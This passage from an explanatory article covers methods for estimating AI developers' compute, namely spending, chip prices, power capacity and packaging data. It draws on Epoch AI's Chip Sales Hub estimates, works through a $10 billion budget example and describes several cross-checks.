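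The right price depends on the spending figure. Dividing the $10 billion invoice by $36,000 gives 278,000 GPUs, 11% more than the developer received, because the lower price is correct only with the net cost of $9 billion. Warrants are also hard to value, because the shares may rise or fall and the seller may release the warrants only after further orders.

Epoch AI notes that Nvidia also invests directly in smaller cloud companies so that a few powerful buyers do not dominate its market. Nvidia receives shares in return, so the investment acts as a discount on chips only if Nvidia pays more for the shares than they are worth. If it paid $2 billion for shares worth $1.5 billion and the company then bought $10 billion of chips, the discount would be $500 million, or 5%. The investment may have a larger effect on how much the customer can spend. Extrapolating the customer's recent spending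 therefore means assuming that Nvidia or someone else will keep providing the money.

Ordinary discounts seem modest. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the largest cloud companies pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller ones. If the largest companies make up half the market, they get only 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies, because their discount already lowers that average.

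Under a long contract, a developer's price can differ from the market price by much more. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's cloud contracts from 2025 cost about $1.34 an hour per H100-equivalent. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month, starting in October. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they provide about 280,000 H100-equivalents at $4.50 an hour each. A researcher who assumed $2 an hour would estimate 630,000 H100-equivalents. The high price probably reflects the shortage of chips in 2026, though it may also cover other services or more powerful chips than Epoch AI assumes.

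Some contracts charge for capacity whether or not the customer uses it. Under such a contract, a developer that pays $2 an hour and uses 80% of the hours pays $2.50 for each hour it uses. Dividing its spending by $2 gives the hours of compute available to it, and dividing by $2.50 gives the hours it used.

### Starting from quantities

Spending estimates need a check that uses different data. One option is to estimate a supplier's total chip sales from its revenue and average price, and then work out each buyer's share. Epoch AI used Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' reports and the buyers' spending to attribute about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

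Electrical power gives another estimate, but the result depends heavily on which chips use the power. A megawatt of computing equipment provides about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 could therefore supply between 1.3 million and 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI would have fewer chips.

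Manufacturing capacity limits how many chips can be made. Advanced AI chips need a packaging step that joins the processor to its memory, and analysts estimate how much of TSMC's packaging capacity each customer has reserved. Chip counts based on these estimates can exceed deliveries, because chips are packaged before they are shipped.

Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows how useful this information can be. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Epoch AI's original account of its method, estimates that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of these chips by the end of 2025. The researchers counted 1.3 million in two data-centre campuses built for Anthropic and judged that these campuses held about half the total. Morgan Stanley had used packaging data to forecast production of 1.1 million to 1.4 million chips in 2025, but the researchers thought this forecast was too low.

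In February 2026, Amazon disclosed a total of just over 1.4 million chips, so their estimate was about 1.8 times too high. Satellite images and company statements had given a reasonable count of the chips at two sites, but guessing the number of Amazon's chips elsewhere caused a large error. The packaging forecast was much closer. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number and has lowered its count for the two campuses to about 1 million.

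### The AI Chip Sales Hub

Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales Hub combines these methods. It estimates quarterly sales of chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, Epoch AI proceeds as follows:

1. It takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing products and removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud services.
2. It divides the rest among chip models, mainly using what executives tell investors.
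3. It divides each model's revenue by a range of likely prices, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range, and reports the median and a 90% interval.

The price ranges have to allow for servers, because Nvidia sells some of its chips in complete systems. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than the chips alone. But Nvidia sold most of its H100s to other companies that assembled the servers, so Epoch AI thinks the effect on Nvidia's average revenue per chip was much smaller.

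Epoch AI estimates how many TPUs Google buys by dividing its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI's median price for the latest TPU in the data is $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

Epoch AI says that most of the hub's 90% intervals span about a factor of two. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates. The intervals for combined totals may be too narrow. For Google, Epoch AI adds 1.23 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips to 3.73 million of TPUs and gives the total a 90% interval of 4.25 million to 5.85 million. That interval assumes that errors in the two parts are independent, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a simplification. If both parts were too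 high or too low together, the interval would run from about 4.0 million to 6.1 million.

Other Epoch AI projects assign the chips to owners and then to the developers who use them. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals for the last column.

| Company | Owned | Owned and in operation | Used by its AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (DeepMind) | 4.98 | 3.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
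| Meta (Superintelligence Labs) | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| OpenAI | very little | very little | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | very little | very little | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | about 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) |

Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind probably had slightly less than OpenAI. The rest of Google's chips were waiting for installation, serving cloud customers or running products such as search and advertising. DeepMind's share is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI puts it at 46% of Google's working chips, with an interval of 32% to 67%, and says this involves "significant guesswork".

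Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of this compute serves other customers, so the five companies' capital spending is a poor measure of how much compute AI developers have.

By mid-2026, SpaceX's two main sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had rented all of the older site, which had about 280,000 of them, and part of the newer one. Adding the chips SpaceX owned to those Anthropic used would count the rented ones twice.

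### A $10 billion budget

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on its own data centres over the course of 2025 and fills them with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The amount in operation at the end of the year is

H100-equivalents = budget ÷ (chip price + other capital costs per GPU) × 2.53 × share in operation

Buyers spent almost equal amounts on GB200s and GB300s in 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. At $37,000 for a GB200 and $43,000 for a GB300, the average price is about $40,000. Both count as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The example's price range runs from $33,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the GB200, to $49,000, the top of its range for the GB300.

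The other capital costs come to about $44,000 per GPU, as in the first table. The low value of $18,000 applies if the developer leases its buildings and pays the rent from another budget. The high value of about $71,000 comes from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Rasgon's figures imply a total of about $40 billion per gigawatt of site power, a third more than Epoch AI's total, and subtracting the chip's price gives the high value per GPU.

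If the developer receives chips evenly through the year, with a one-quarter delay 75% of them will be operating at year-end. Delays of half a quarter and two quarters give 87.5% and 50%.

The central values give about 119,000 GPUs, or 301,000 H100-equivalents, of which 226,000 are in operation. The last column of the table shows how the result changes when only one input varies.

| Input | Least compute | Central | Most compute | H100-equivalents in operation |
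|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $49,000 | $40,000 | $33,000 | 204,000–246,000 |
| Other capital costs per GPU | $71,000 | $44,000 | $18,000 | 171,000–327,000 |
| Share in operation | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 151,000–264,000 |

The result is 105,000 if all three inputs take their worst values and 434,000 if they all take their best. The inputs are unlikely to all be that extreme at once. If they vary independently, a more reasonable range is about 140,000 to 340,000.

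Capital costs other than chips contribute most to the range, followed by the delay. The chip price contributes only about 5% of the combined variance, for two reasons. Chips account for about half the cost, so a 10% error in their price changes the result by 5%. The price range also already comes from reports of what large buyers pay. A price derived from consumer cards could be wrong by a factor of two or more and would matter much more.

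If the researcher learns that the $10 billion budget includes buildings, the $18,000 value no longer applies, and the installation delay becomes the largest source of uncertainty. The delay affects only estimates of how many chips are running on a particular date, because nearly all of them will be running a few months later.

At 40% of their peak speed, the 226,000 H100-equivalents in operation could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. At 30%, they would perform a quarter fewer.

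### Checking the estimate

CoreWeave's plans allow the budget estimate to be checked against power. The company expects to add about 850 megawatts in 2026 and spend $30 billion to $35 billion on capital equipment. At that ratio, $10 billion would add 243 to 283 megawatts. Using Epoch AI's figures of 2,080 watts per GB200 and 2,258 watts per GB300, that would power 272,000 to 345,000 H100-equivalents. The budget estimate of 301,000, before allowing for installation delays, is near the middle of this range.

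This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use nearly the same figure for power per GPU. If Blackwell servers needed more power than Epoch AI assumes, both results would be too high, so the check mainly supports the cost per gigawatt. CoreWeave may also spend part of its 2026 budget on capacity that opens in 2027.

Meta provides a check that does not depend on power. Its capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates of its chip purchases imply that it added about 1.48 million H100-equivalents. That is 206,000 per $10 billion, a third below the budget estimate. The difference would disappear if about 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI, which is plausible because the company also buys ordinary servers. But this check is also partly circular, because Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales partly to fit Meta's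 capital spending.

When two such estimates disagree, the direction and timing of the gap help explain it. If the estimate based on spending is higher, the developer may have paid more than the assumed prices, spent part of the budget on something else, or still have chips in storage. A gap caused by stored chips should close within a few quarters, but one caused by a wrong price would persist. If the estimate based on quantities is higher, another company may have paid for some of the hardware, or the developer may have cheaper chips than the researcher assumed.

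Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% as large, according to an OpenAI memo to investors. If each company's compute grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, OpenAI paid about $2.07 an hour per H100-equivalent and Anthropic about $1.38.

Cheaper chips could explain much of this difference, since Amazon's Trainium2 probably supplied about half of Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic may also have added most of its compute late in the year, in which case it used less on average and paid more per hour than this calculation suggests. Or OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic's spending in early 2026 would help separate these explanations. A sharp rise without much new capacity would suggest that Anthropic added most of its compute late in 2025, while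 a lasting gap in cost per hour would suggest cheaper chips.
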